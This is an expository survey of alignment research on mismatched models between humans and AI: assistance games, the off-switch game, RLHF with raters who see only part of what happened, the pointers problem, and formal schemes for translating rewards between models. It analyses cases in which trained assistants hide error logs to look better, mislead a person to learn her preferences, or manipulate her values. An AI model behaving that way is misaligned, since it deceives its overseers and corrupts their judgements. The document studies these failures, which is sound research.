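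If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the shortened list which ones do, which she couldn't learn from the full list. So her doing better with the shortened list only seems to contradict the classic theorem that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. The shortened list is less informative only if she doesn't know why versions are missing.

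Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, taking into account what the human can infer from knowing that policy. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. The proof extends the argument for a single decision-maker. If another policy with the same effects would give the human a more informative signal, the assistant can switch to it, and the human can ignore the extra information and act as before.

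The assistant has no need to hide individual items if it knows nothing that the woman doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication is this easy, because reading takes time and the two may not understand each other. A warning that a cup is "contaminated" is useful to her only if the assistant uses the word for the cups she would call dirty.

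### Finding out what the human wants

The third reason is to learn the human's preferences. A person has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processing or is an ordinary one, and a little about which of two makes of processor it has. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose a type of machine for her. Getting the make right is worth 1 now, and getting the type right is worth 10 later.

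Suppose both computers are ordinary machines and each of her possible preferences is equally likely at the start. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite make and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about the type she prefers, so its later choice is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it falsely shows one computer as a graphics machine, it learns from her choice which type she wants. She gets her preferred make only half the time, but the later choice is worth 10, for an average total of 10.5.

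She could earn the same 10.5 without being misled if the two had agreed on a code, such as "pick the left one if you prefer graphics machines". Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this. The incentive also goes away if both sides can send messages freely, but messages from the assistant alone don't help, since she has the missing information. They accept that an assistant with only one decision to make could ask her, but asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome.

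### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which hiding a product both conveys and destroys information. Each of the five products has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those that look worst to it. The human then makes a noisy choice among the rest, based on the attribute she sees.

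When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the average reward. The best number of products to hide increased with the number of attributes the assistant could see. In runs where it saw two attributes and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. Hiding products became less worthwhile as she became more rational.

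The exact averages for three extreme cases show the size of these effects:

| Products hidden | She picks the best she sees, assistant sees no attributes | She picks the best she sees, assistant sees all five | She picks at random, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

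If the two could pool everything they saw, they would average 1.48. Hiding two or three products therefore adds a little over half as much as full communication would.

### When the assistant acts without asking

Different observations also affect whether an assistant should let a person overrule it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is for version 1 or version 2. All four combinations are equally likely. Running version 1 code is worth 3 on version 1 and −1 on version 2, while running version 2 code is worth −5 on version 1 and 5 on version 2. Not running the code is worth 0.

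If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. If either could pass on everything they saw, the other could safely decide alone. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, though not all of it, sometimes makes the best assistant defer to her less.

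### Raters who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The standard method assumes that these raters see everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when they don't. Their rater sees signals, forms a belief B about the sequence of states behind them, and compares episodes by their expected total reward under that belief. A standard learner then infers

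G_obs(episode) = Σ B(sequence | what the rater saw) · G(sequence), summed over the sequences she considers possible,

where G is the true total reward. This formula is for signals that depend on the state without any randomness. The trained system maximises G_obs, which measures how good its behaviour looks.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5, or −6 if the assistant hides the error message. The rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it or it hid a failure. The table compares two cases. In case A, the installation succeeds half the time and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 50 per cent likely. In case B, it succeeds one time in ten and she thinks a hidden failure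 is 90 per cent likely.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | A: true value | A: value to the rater | B: true value | B: value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, training produces an assistant that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the system more than they would the best policy, which makes the system look better. In case B, the assistant should stop, but a suspicious rater would penalize it for an empty log, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to have its work appear in the log. They call this overjustification, meaning that the rater underestimates the system less than they would the best policy, but the system achieves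 less.

They prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever training prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided that the signals contain no randomness. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy looks better than the best one but is truly worse, the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk.

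An assistant in an assistance game may reveal errors rather than hide them. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The assistant gains by telling her the truth because its reward depends on what she does with the information, whereas an assistant in RLHF gains from her approval.

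### What stays ambiguous when the rater's beliefs are known

Even a learner that takes the rater's beliefs into account can't always work out what she wants. Her choices depend only on the averages of G under her beliefs, so two reward functions that give the same averages produce the same choices. Lang and colleagues call the part of G that her choices leave undetermined the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has turned off error messages. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks the two cases are equally likely. Then a reward of 10 for each case fits her choices exactly as well as a reward of 0 for success with messages on and 20 for success with messages off. A learner that settled on the second pair of rewards would turn the messages off, and more comparisons from the same rater couldn't correct it. In another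 of the paper's examples, the comparisons do determine the total reward up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The learner that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

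With real raters, the learner would also have to find out what they believe. Lang and colleagues point out that nobody forms beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses such feature-based models, but its guarantee fails if the model doesn't cover the person's true beliefs. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that this doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor to look for deception in the full record.

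### Two views of one state space

All these models give the human and the AI different signals about the same state, but keep one state set S, one set of dynamics T and one reward defined on S. The same is true of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), in which each side has private information. The table shows how far different signals help with the six kinds of mismatch.

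| Mismatch | Tea example | Do separate observations cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations differ | She sees the cup from across the room | Yes |
| AI lacks a feature | The robot can't detect dirt | Yes, if S includes dirt |
| Reward depends on history | She wants one coffee a day | Yes, if S records the coffees |
| Human groups the AI's states | "Hot" covers 60 °C and 80 °C | Only if she plans as though she knew about both |
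| Dynamics differ | She trusts the saucer | Only while she is uncertain, not if she is stubbornly wrong |
| Human variable has no counterpart | She wants happy ghosts | No |

A larger S can include whatever either side misses, and this works well for dirt when the robot knows the woman's rewards. Suppose S records whether the cup is clean, and the robot can't see dirt but knows her rewards are 10 and −5. If she abandons a hot drink, then with α at 0.2 the robot raises its probability that the cup is dirty from 50 to 86 per cent, and it can fetch another cup. If the robot doesn't know her rewards either, it also has to consider that she may have abandoned the drink because she dislikes hot tea.

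The reply is weaker when the woman groups states. Suppose she can only tell "hot" from "not hot", and tea at 60 °C and 80 °C is equally likely. If her tea is still hot after a minute, a rational player in the game infers that it started at 80 °C, is now at 60 °C, and will be cold in another minute. A woman who plans with "hot" as a single state still expects it to stay hot with probability 0.5. The two women receive the same signals and differ in how they reason, so no change to the observations can distinguish them.

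The designer could add a hidden fact to S about whether saucers keep tea hot, which the robot knows and the woman doesn't. She could start out 95 per cent sure that they do. But a rational player would conclude that they don't after finding one covered cup cold, so the game doesn't describe a woman who still trusts saucers after ten cold cups.

The rater in Lang and colleagues' model could remain that stubborn, because B need not follow from the evidence. But the model allows beliefs only about sequences of states that can occur, so the designer would still have to add a world in which saucers work. Adding states also makes the reward harder to identify, because each new state that looks the same to the rater as an old one adds another reward to infer from the same comparisons. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the problem Lang and colleagues study from another, in which people mispredict what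 will happen after they have dealt with an AI. Showing them more of what has already happened wouldn't necessarily correct those predictions.

Adding ghosts to S is harder than adding dirt, because dirt has physical effects that a model can describe. To add happy ghosts, the designer would first have to decide how ghosts behave and what makes them happy.

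## When a variable the human values has no counterpart in the AI's model

In his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that wanting ghosts to be happy is only the most obvious case of a problem that affects nearly everything people value.

### The premises and the dilemma

Wentworth starts with a person who reasons perfectly, so that nothing in the argument depends on human bias. She has a causal model, a network of variables X in which some influence others, and a utility function u, which plays the part of the reward. She picks the action x that maximises

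E[u(X) | do(X_a = x)].

Here X_a is the variable for her own action, and "do" means that she sets its value herself instead of merely learning what it is. The argument then needs four premises:

1. People value things they infer. They care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. These things are latent variables, and even a perfect reasoner can't always work out their values from sense data.
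2. People want these things to be so, and not merely to seem so. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out.
3. These things get their meaning from the person's own model. People had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so a list of physical facts can't be what their values take as input.
4. A more accurate model may not contain the same things. Designers can choose the AI's model, but they can't choose the human's.

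The AI also has to choose actions by their expected utility, which it needs a model to calculate. If it uses the human's model, with variables X, the expected utility is well defined, but the predictions are only as good as hers. If it uses its own model, with variables Y, it predicts better, but her utility function u is defined on X, not on Y. Wentworth compares this to a program that searches text but has no text to search.

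If the AI had a function f that turned its own variables into the human's, it could avoid this problem by maximising u(f(Y)). This function would play the same role as the map g in lifting. The pointers problem is to find out which functions of which variables, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. The problem remains even without the assumption of a single consistent utility function. Wentworth treats a person with conflicting desires as several agents, and each agent's utility still depends on latent variables. He says the problem doesn't apply to an AI that only imitates people, because it never has to evaluate outcomes, though it inherits human shortcomings.

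Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem either, because she can judge only what she is shown, like the raters who saw only a log. She would penalise mass graves in the news but not an unreported massacre, so the AI might conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but then she has to predict what each action will do, and some actions may not fit her model of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of asking someone from a premodern society about genetic engineering.

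### Strangers she will never meet

People care about the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, which seems odd if values are a function of variables in their heads. Wentworth explains this by analogy to a program that represents an infinite list in a small memory by storing a rule that generates the entries and computing only those it needs. A person's model may likewise contain a general rule about people, which she applies to a particular stranger only when a decision requires it.

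Her utility can work in the same way. Suppose it is a sum with one term for each person,

u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …,

and her choice affects only the third. The other terms are the same under every option, so she compares the values of f₃ and ignores the rest. She values everyone in the sum without ever calculating the sum.

The same cancellation prevents an observer from inferring her values. If the woman's shop stocks a single brand of tea, she makes the same choices however much she values the happiness of the tea pickers, just as her choices among drinks that were all at 80 °C couldn't show whether she wanted them hot. How much she values the pickers' happiness matters once her robot can order from two estates, one of which treats its pickers much better.

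This is a serious problem, but it differs from the dilemma because the robot's model may well contain the pickers and their happiness, and lack only the weight the human gives that happiness. The dilemma returns if the model represents only how happy the pickers look, because the robot then can't tell a forced smile from a real one.

### Related problems

Abram Demski wrote a follow-up in 2021, also called *The Pointers Problem*, because he thought people were confusing several problems with one another. He assumes that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough once a powerful system optimises for it. He separates five problems, which the table illustrates with the tea robot.

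| Problem | What goes wrong | Tea example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI to maximise their judgements | She can't compare a thousand plans for next year's tea |
| Compressed pointers | Designers can't write out a person's values, so they need a short specification that leads the AI to learn them | "Find out what she wants and serve it" has to replace a full list |
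| Identifiability | Many different values fit the same behaviour | Her purchases don't reveal how much she cares about the pickers |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI knows her values exactly, but they refer to variables its model lacks | It knows that she wants happy ghosts |
| Wireheading and manipulation | An AI that is unsure of her values can gain by making them easier to satisfy | It persuades her to like cold tea |

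Under this division, the example of the strangers is mostly an identifiability problem. Demski reads Wentworth's essay as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplified values. Solving the mismatch would do little about manipulation, and a poor solution might strengthen the incentive to manipulate.

Wentworth commented on Demski's essay that people probably never evaluate their values, and only compare actions that differ in a few ways. Amplifying someone's values would then mean helping her compare actions that differ in more complicated ways, such as the thousand plans for tea.

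### Ghosts

Demski argues that the absence of ghosts does no harm by itself, even though ghosts seem to be the purest case of ontology mismatch, because if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about their happiness.

Suppose the woman in the tea robot example leaves out a cup of tea every night for the ghosts. The cup is worth 5 to her if ghosts are there to enjoy it, and brewing it has a penalty of 1 either way. She is 90 per cent sure that ghosts exist, so in her model the cup is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. The robot puts the probability at one in a thousand, which makes the cup worth about −1. The robot can calculate this because her model includes the possibility that there are no ghosts, and her utility function gives that possibility a value. Whether the robot should act on its own probability or hers is a separate dispute, but both expected values are well defined.

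However, her behaviour may not reveal what she wants in the world without ghosts. A commenter on Demski's essay notes that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also be following her culture's customs, or may like incense. If the woman enjoys her nightly ritual, the robot shouldn't end it just because there are no ghosts to drink the tea.

Demski first makes the case harder by imagining a community whose members try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. Learning that there are no ghosts would shock them. But an AI that can predict how these people would revise their values can still help them, because their beliefs already determine the revision.

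Demski then supposes that the people who believed in ghosts wouldn't trust their own reaction. They might drop the ghosts and keep everything else. They might give up every value they had explained by ghosts, leaving pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to keep what they would have come to value anyway and discard what the belief had distorted. Even if the AI could predict which option they would choose, it couldn't infer from that which one they would think right after careful reflection. He considers this need for philosophical help the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

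Another commenter finds this version contrived because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still protects her family. This is a good reply about ghosts, at least for most people today, but it is less convincing for a concept that many values depend on. If a detailed account of the brain had no single variable for happiness, most of a person's values would be affected.

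### Depression

Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as if it were one hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms. Many psychologists think instead that the symptoms cause and reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. Suppose people want to get rid of depression but can't hold the detailed picture in their heads, and the AI's more accurate model contains only the linked symptoms, with no variable for depression.

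A version with two symptoms, bad sleep and low mood, shows how the dilemma arises. In the woman's model, half of all patients at a clinic have depression. Each symptom has a probability of 0.9 in patients with depression and 0.1 in those without. The AI's model has no variable for depression. In it, half the patients sleep badly, and low mood follows with probability 0.82 in those who do and 0.18 in those who don't.

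| | Her model | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood among patients who sleep badly | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Low mood among patients who sleep well | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Low mood if a treatment makes every patient sleep well | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Depression if a treatment makes every patient sleep well | 0.50 | no such variable |

The two models make the same predictions for untreated patients, so only a trial of the treatment could show which is right. Suppose the trial supports the AI's model. If the AI still plans with her model, it expects the treatment to leave depression at 0.50, so it has no reason to offer a treatment that works. If it plans with its own model, it expects the treatment to greatly reduce low mood, but her goal of less depression no longer refers to anything in that model.

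The AI could try to translate by copying the way she diagnoses. Her model gives a patient with both symptoms a 0.99 probability of depression, a patient with one symptom 0.5, and a patient with neither 0.01. Applied to the AI's forecast, this rule gives the sleep treatment an average of 0.10, much better than 0.50. But if the diagnosis relies on what patients report, a drug that makes them claim to sleep well and feel fine scores even better, at 0.01. Demski warns against this kind of failure, in which the AI's goal becomes convincing people that depression is gone.

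### When no translation is good

Wentworth proposes treating the human's and the AI's models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the most faithful of several bad ones could still lead the AI to do harm. He wants an AI that fails safely in such cases, preferably because of how its goal works rather than because of an extra rule.

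His alternative starts from what the person believes. She may not understand the AI's model, but she can still judge whether its estimate of depression tracks the truth. In her model, the AI's estimate must correlate with how depressed people really are, rather than with her own estimate, because the AI could achieve the latter by fooling her.

She can even trust the AI's estimate above her own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology, understands philosophy well, and has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. If the woman trusted none of the AI's estimates in this way, the AI would have no approved quantity to maximise, which looks like the safe failure that Demski wants. The arrangement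 relies on her judging experts well, and a persuasive AI could exploit that.

### Variables that track real patterns

Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to structures in the world, though ghosts and depression could be exceptions. An observer who looks at one tree learns a good deal about other trees. An alien with a very different model could discover this too, because a pattern that helps with prediction isn't just a product of one person's mind.

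By this standard, depression is partly real even in the AI's model, because how a patient sleeps helps predict her mood. The woman's word "depression" therefore refers to a pattern of symptoms, though not to the single cause she has in mind. The pattern alone doesn't determine whether a patient who now sleeps well but still has a low mood is half cured or not cured at all.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski doubts that a general method for matching variables exists or is needed. He argues that how to deal with a mismatch depends on the person's preferences. Wentworth replies that the problem is probably solvable if the method can return an error, instead of a wrong answer, when a variable has no match, as with ghosts. He expects few errors in practice because he thinks different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. He agrees that the AI has no obviously correct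 way to proceed after an error.

They disagree largely about how often concepts converge, and neither offers a test. Another commenter on the essay points out that successive theories in physics have used words such as "gravity" for rather different things. This also counts against the suggestion that an English word is enough to find the right variable in an AI's model.

### A person whose model changes

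In a review of Wentworth's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out a different omission, that people learn. A person either has no fixed model of the world or has one that is really a prior over many possible models. The woman who now thinks of depression as a single cause could read about the linked symptoms and change her mind, and she would still want patients to get better. This makes it less puzzling that her values refer to things in a model that turns out to be wrong.

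The human's values would have to apply to every model she might come to accept, including ones she has never considered. Kosoy grants that this still needs explaining and sketches a formal answer in the review. Her earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), studied agents that can't perceive their reward and can only estimate it through experiments, some of which have serious drawbacks.

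She also considers the problem important but not very new. Peter de Blanc had described an "ontological crisis", in which an agent replaces its model of the world and has to work out what its old goal means in the new one. In Wentworth's version, the goal passes from a person to an AI. This is harder in one respect, because an agent that revises its own model can inspect both the old and the new one, whereas an AI, as Wentworth points out, cannot inspect a person's model. It has to reconstruct that model from the person's behaviour, perhaps with help from their own imperfect account of what they think.

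## Formal proposals for translating a reward between two models

An agent that revises its own model has both the old model and the new one, so translating its goal from one to the other becomes a mathematical problem. Five formal proposals address this problem or a version in which one of the models belongs to a person.

The proposals are easier to compare on a small example. The woman distinguishes clean cups from dirty ones. In her model, washing a cup makes it clean and using it makes it dirty. The robot distinguishes clean, tea-stained and coffee-stained cups. In its model, washing makes any cup clean, and using a cup leaves a tea stain or a coffee stain, each with probability 0.5. Both can see only whether the cup shines, which only clean cups do. A good translation of her reward for a hot drink should give 10 to the robot's clean state and −5 to both stained states.

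### Matching the dynamics of two finite models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has a utility function on the states of an old model and then adopts a new model. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The two models must have the same actions and signals.

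The method looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(c | s) · U₀(c), summed over the old states c.

It also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, one can translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise the total misfit

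Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ), with both sums over the actions x.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the starting states. It is zero when the simulation is exact.

The cup example has a perfect solution, in which every term is zero. The map φ sends "clean" to "clean" and both stains to "dirty", and ψ sends "dirty" to each stain with probability 0.5. The translated utilities are 10 for "clean" and −5 for each stain.

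De Blanc's own example has no perfect solution. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

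| New cell | Corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | old cell 1 |
| 2 | old cell 2 |
| 3 | old cell 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | old cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | old cell 4 (right end) |

The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

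De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of most cells, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time. The old model also poorly predicts moves from the middle cell. A left move from there leads to cell 2, but the simulation puts the agent at the left end with a probability of 51 per cent.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't specify what to do when the agent's sensors change, which matters if one model is a person's and the other a robot's. He considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal on the agent's sense data, whose form stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world outside, and an agent that pursues a signal may manipulate the signal.

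### Rewards defined by possible experiments

Kosoy also wants rewards that concern the outside world, but defines them to apply to every model from the start. Her 2019 paper first shows why an agent can't just attach rewards to arbitrary hidden states. Suppose an agent has two actions and always receives the same signal. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't learn this through practice, so it averages 0.5 per step, while an informed agent would earn 1.

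Kosoy attaches rewards to "instrumental states." An instrumental state specifies the probability of every signal the agent might receive, for every way it might act from then on. In any model with the same actions and signals, each state corresponds to an instrumental state, so one reward function works for all of these models. If the agent can see only whether a cup shines, a tea-stained cup and a coffee-stained cup have the same instrumental state, because neither shines until somebody washes it, so they must have the same reward.

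Kosoy adds that if a state is indistinguishable from a lottery between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. For example, if a covered cup behaves in every observable way like an even chance of a clean cup or a dirty one, a drink in it must be worth 2.5. She sees no reason why de Blanc's maps should satisfy this rule.

Under these conditions, and if the reward varies continuously, she proves that it equals the average score of some experiment the agent could run from that state. Running the experiment may spoil what it measures, as in her example of a machine whose goal is paperclips and which works levers on a closed box. Opening the shutter lets the machine see the metal inside, but also makes the machinery ruin any metal already shaped. If the agent can see the states fully and can't make irreversible mistakes, she proves that the average reward it loses by having to learn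 shrinks towards zero as it becomes more patient.

Restricting rewards to things an experiment could reveal rules out some ordinary values. A destroyed robot receives the same blank signal forever, so everything that might happen afterwards is a single instrumental state with a single reward. A bodyguard robot would have no reason to prefer dying to save someone over dying for nothing. Kosoy discusses several ways round this, including an outside adviser who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. She also leaves open how to extend a reward from one particular model to all instrumental states, though she suggests, among other options, choosing the extension with the shortest computer program.

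### A minimal model that every hypothesis refines

Kosoy's later review of Wentworth's essay sketches a construction in which the person has a minimal model. This model lists a few states and gives each a reward, but it specifies the dynamics only partly, by giving a set of permitted probabilities for what happens next after each state and action. Each detailed hypothesis about the world must come with a map from its states to the minimal ones, and its dynamics must stay within the permitted sets. A detailed state then gets the reward of the minimal state it maps to, as in lifting.

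Suppose the woman's minimal model contains "hot" and "not hot". It permits hot tea to stay hot for another minute with any probability from 0 to 1, and requires tea that isn't hot to stay that way unless somebody heats it. The robot's thermometer model maps both 80 °C and 60 °C to "hot". It fits because the minimal model permits both of its probabilities of staying hot, 1 at 80 °C and 0 at 60 °C. A model in which saucers keep tea hot also fits. The woman can therefore change her mind about saucers and still have a well-defined goal.

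If the minimal model instead fixed the probability at 0.5, the thermometer model would fail, because the probability isn't 0.5 at either temperature. An MDP homomorphism is stricter in this way because it requires the dynamics to match exactly. Kosoy's construction is more flexible because its minimal model specifies so little.

The minimal model never changes, so the woman can only consider hypotheses that fit it. Kosoy also leaves open what a learner can achieve when two hypotheses with different rewards predict the same observations. To use the construction for an assistant, a designer would have to find the person's minimal model, and the sketch gives no method for this.

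### Modelling what a rater believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, starts from a person's ratings instead of a complete model of the world. Its human belief model has four parts:

- a list of features that the person cares about;
- an ontology, which gives the true strength λ of each feature in each possible episode;
- a belief function, which gives the strength ε that the person believes each feature to have, given what she observed;
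- a set of reward vectors that the designer considers possible.

The reward vector R gives each feature a number. The true value of an episode is the sum of λ·R over the features, and the person's rating is the sum of ε·R. If the designer knows the belief model, the ratings give linear equations for R. In one example, a child, Alice, rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The third story, for example, is scary and has a moral lesson. The only solution for R is (−2, 2, 1, −1), so four ratings are enough to predict how much she will enjoy any other story, as long as the features are right.

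Lang and Forré call the model complete if every permitted change in R that affects the true value of some episode also affects some rating. Otherwise, the ratings leave something undetermined. Their example is a programmer who rates code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one sample. If no other sample has a vulnerability, her ratings are compatible with any reward for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding a sample in which she notices a vulnerability solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the first one. The learner can interpret her rating of the first one correctly because it knows what she missed.

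In practice, nobody knows a person's exact features. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a second belief model can replace the true one. The second model covers the true model if, for every reward vector in the true model, it has a reward vector that gives the same true values and the same ratings. If the second model is also complete, any reward vector in it that fits the ratings gives the right values.

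Covering holds if some linear translation L from the second model's features to the person's translates both the true strengths and the believed strengths correctly, so that Lλ₂ = λ and Lε₂ = ε. Lang and Forré call the corresponding map between rewards a morphism of belief models. The designer doesn't need to know L, because the theorem requires only that it exists.

In the cup example, let the robot's features be the numbers of hot drinks served in clean, tea-stained and coffee-stained cups. L adds the last two to get the number served in dirty cups. The woman can't tell the stains apart, so the robot's belief function counts each dirty cup she sees as half tea-stained and half coffee-stained. This model covers hers but isn't complete. Her ratings show that the two rewards average −5, so −15 for tea stains and 5 for coffee stains fit as well as −5 for both. A robot that settled on −15 and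 5, with no clean cup and no way to wash one, would serve her drink in a coffee-stained cup, although she would rather have no drink. The designer can prevent this by allowing only rewards that are equal for the two stains.

Lang and Forré's main example has the same structure. A hand moves on a 2 × 2 grid and should press a button. The rater watches from below, so she can't distinguish an episode from its mirror image with top and bottom swapped. If the reward for pressing is unconstrained, it could be positive for a press in one position and negative for the mirror-image press, and this would be undetectable from her ratings. Requiring the reward to stay the same under rotation and reflection removes the ambiguity. This assumes that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation, which can't be inferred from her ratings alone.

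They then suggest using a large pretrained neural network as the second model:

1. Give the network what the rater saw, and record its internal activations.
2. Find a reward for each activation so that the weighted sum matches her ratings.
3. Give the network the full record of the episode, and apply the same rewards to its activations.

Lang and Forré find sparse autoencoders, a method for finding linear maps from a network's activations to features that people can interpret, somewhat encouraging. But the network in the first step must have the rater's blind spots as well as her information. If it detects a vulnerability that she missed, the second step may credit her good rating to the vulnerability. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest telling the network to think like a typical human rater, or using a less capable version from earlier in its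 training. They caution that a network can imitate a person in its answers while its activations still represent what is true. The theory also assumes an exact translation, and they leave approximate translations and experiments to future work.

### Variables that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of another agent's, without seeing the other agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent may use any latent variable that satisfies a condition they call mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.

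The other condition is redundancy, which holds if X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and the details of two separate portions are nearly independent given the temperature.

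The first theorem is that any latent that mediates determines every latent that is redundant. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Bob's latent mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, and Alice's is redundant, so it can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Then, given Bob's latent, the value of Alice's worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂. These two values are always equal, so Alice's latent is independent of itself given Bob's. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

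The second theorem shows that Alice can't get this guarantee in any other way. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection to X₂, or he might use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

In the cup example, X₁ and X₂ can be the shine on the left and right halves of the cup. Each half shows whether the cup is clean, and given that, neither half provides further information about the other. "Clean" is therefore a natural latent, and any model that explains why the two halves match must contain it in some form. The robot's three-way distinction contains it because "clean" is one of its values.

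#### How much error the guarantee tolerates

The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in redundancy by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent that remain after seeing one observable. With two observables, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

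In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match unless the bias is close to a half. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

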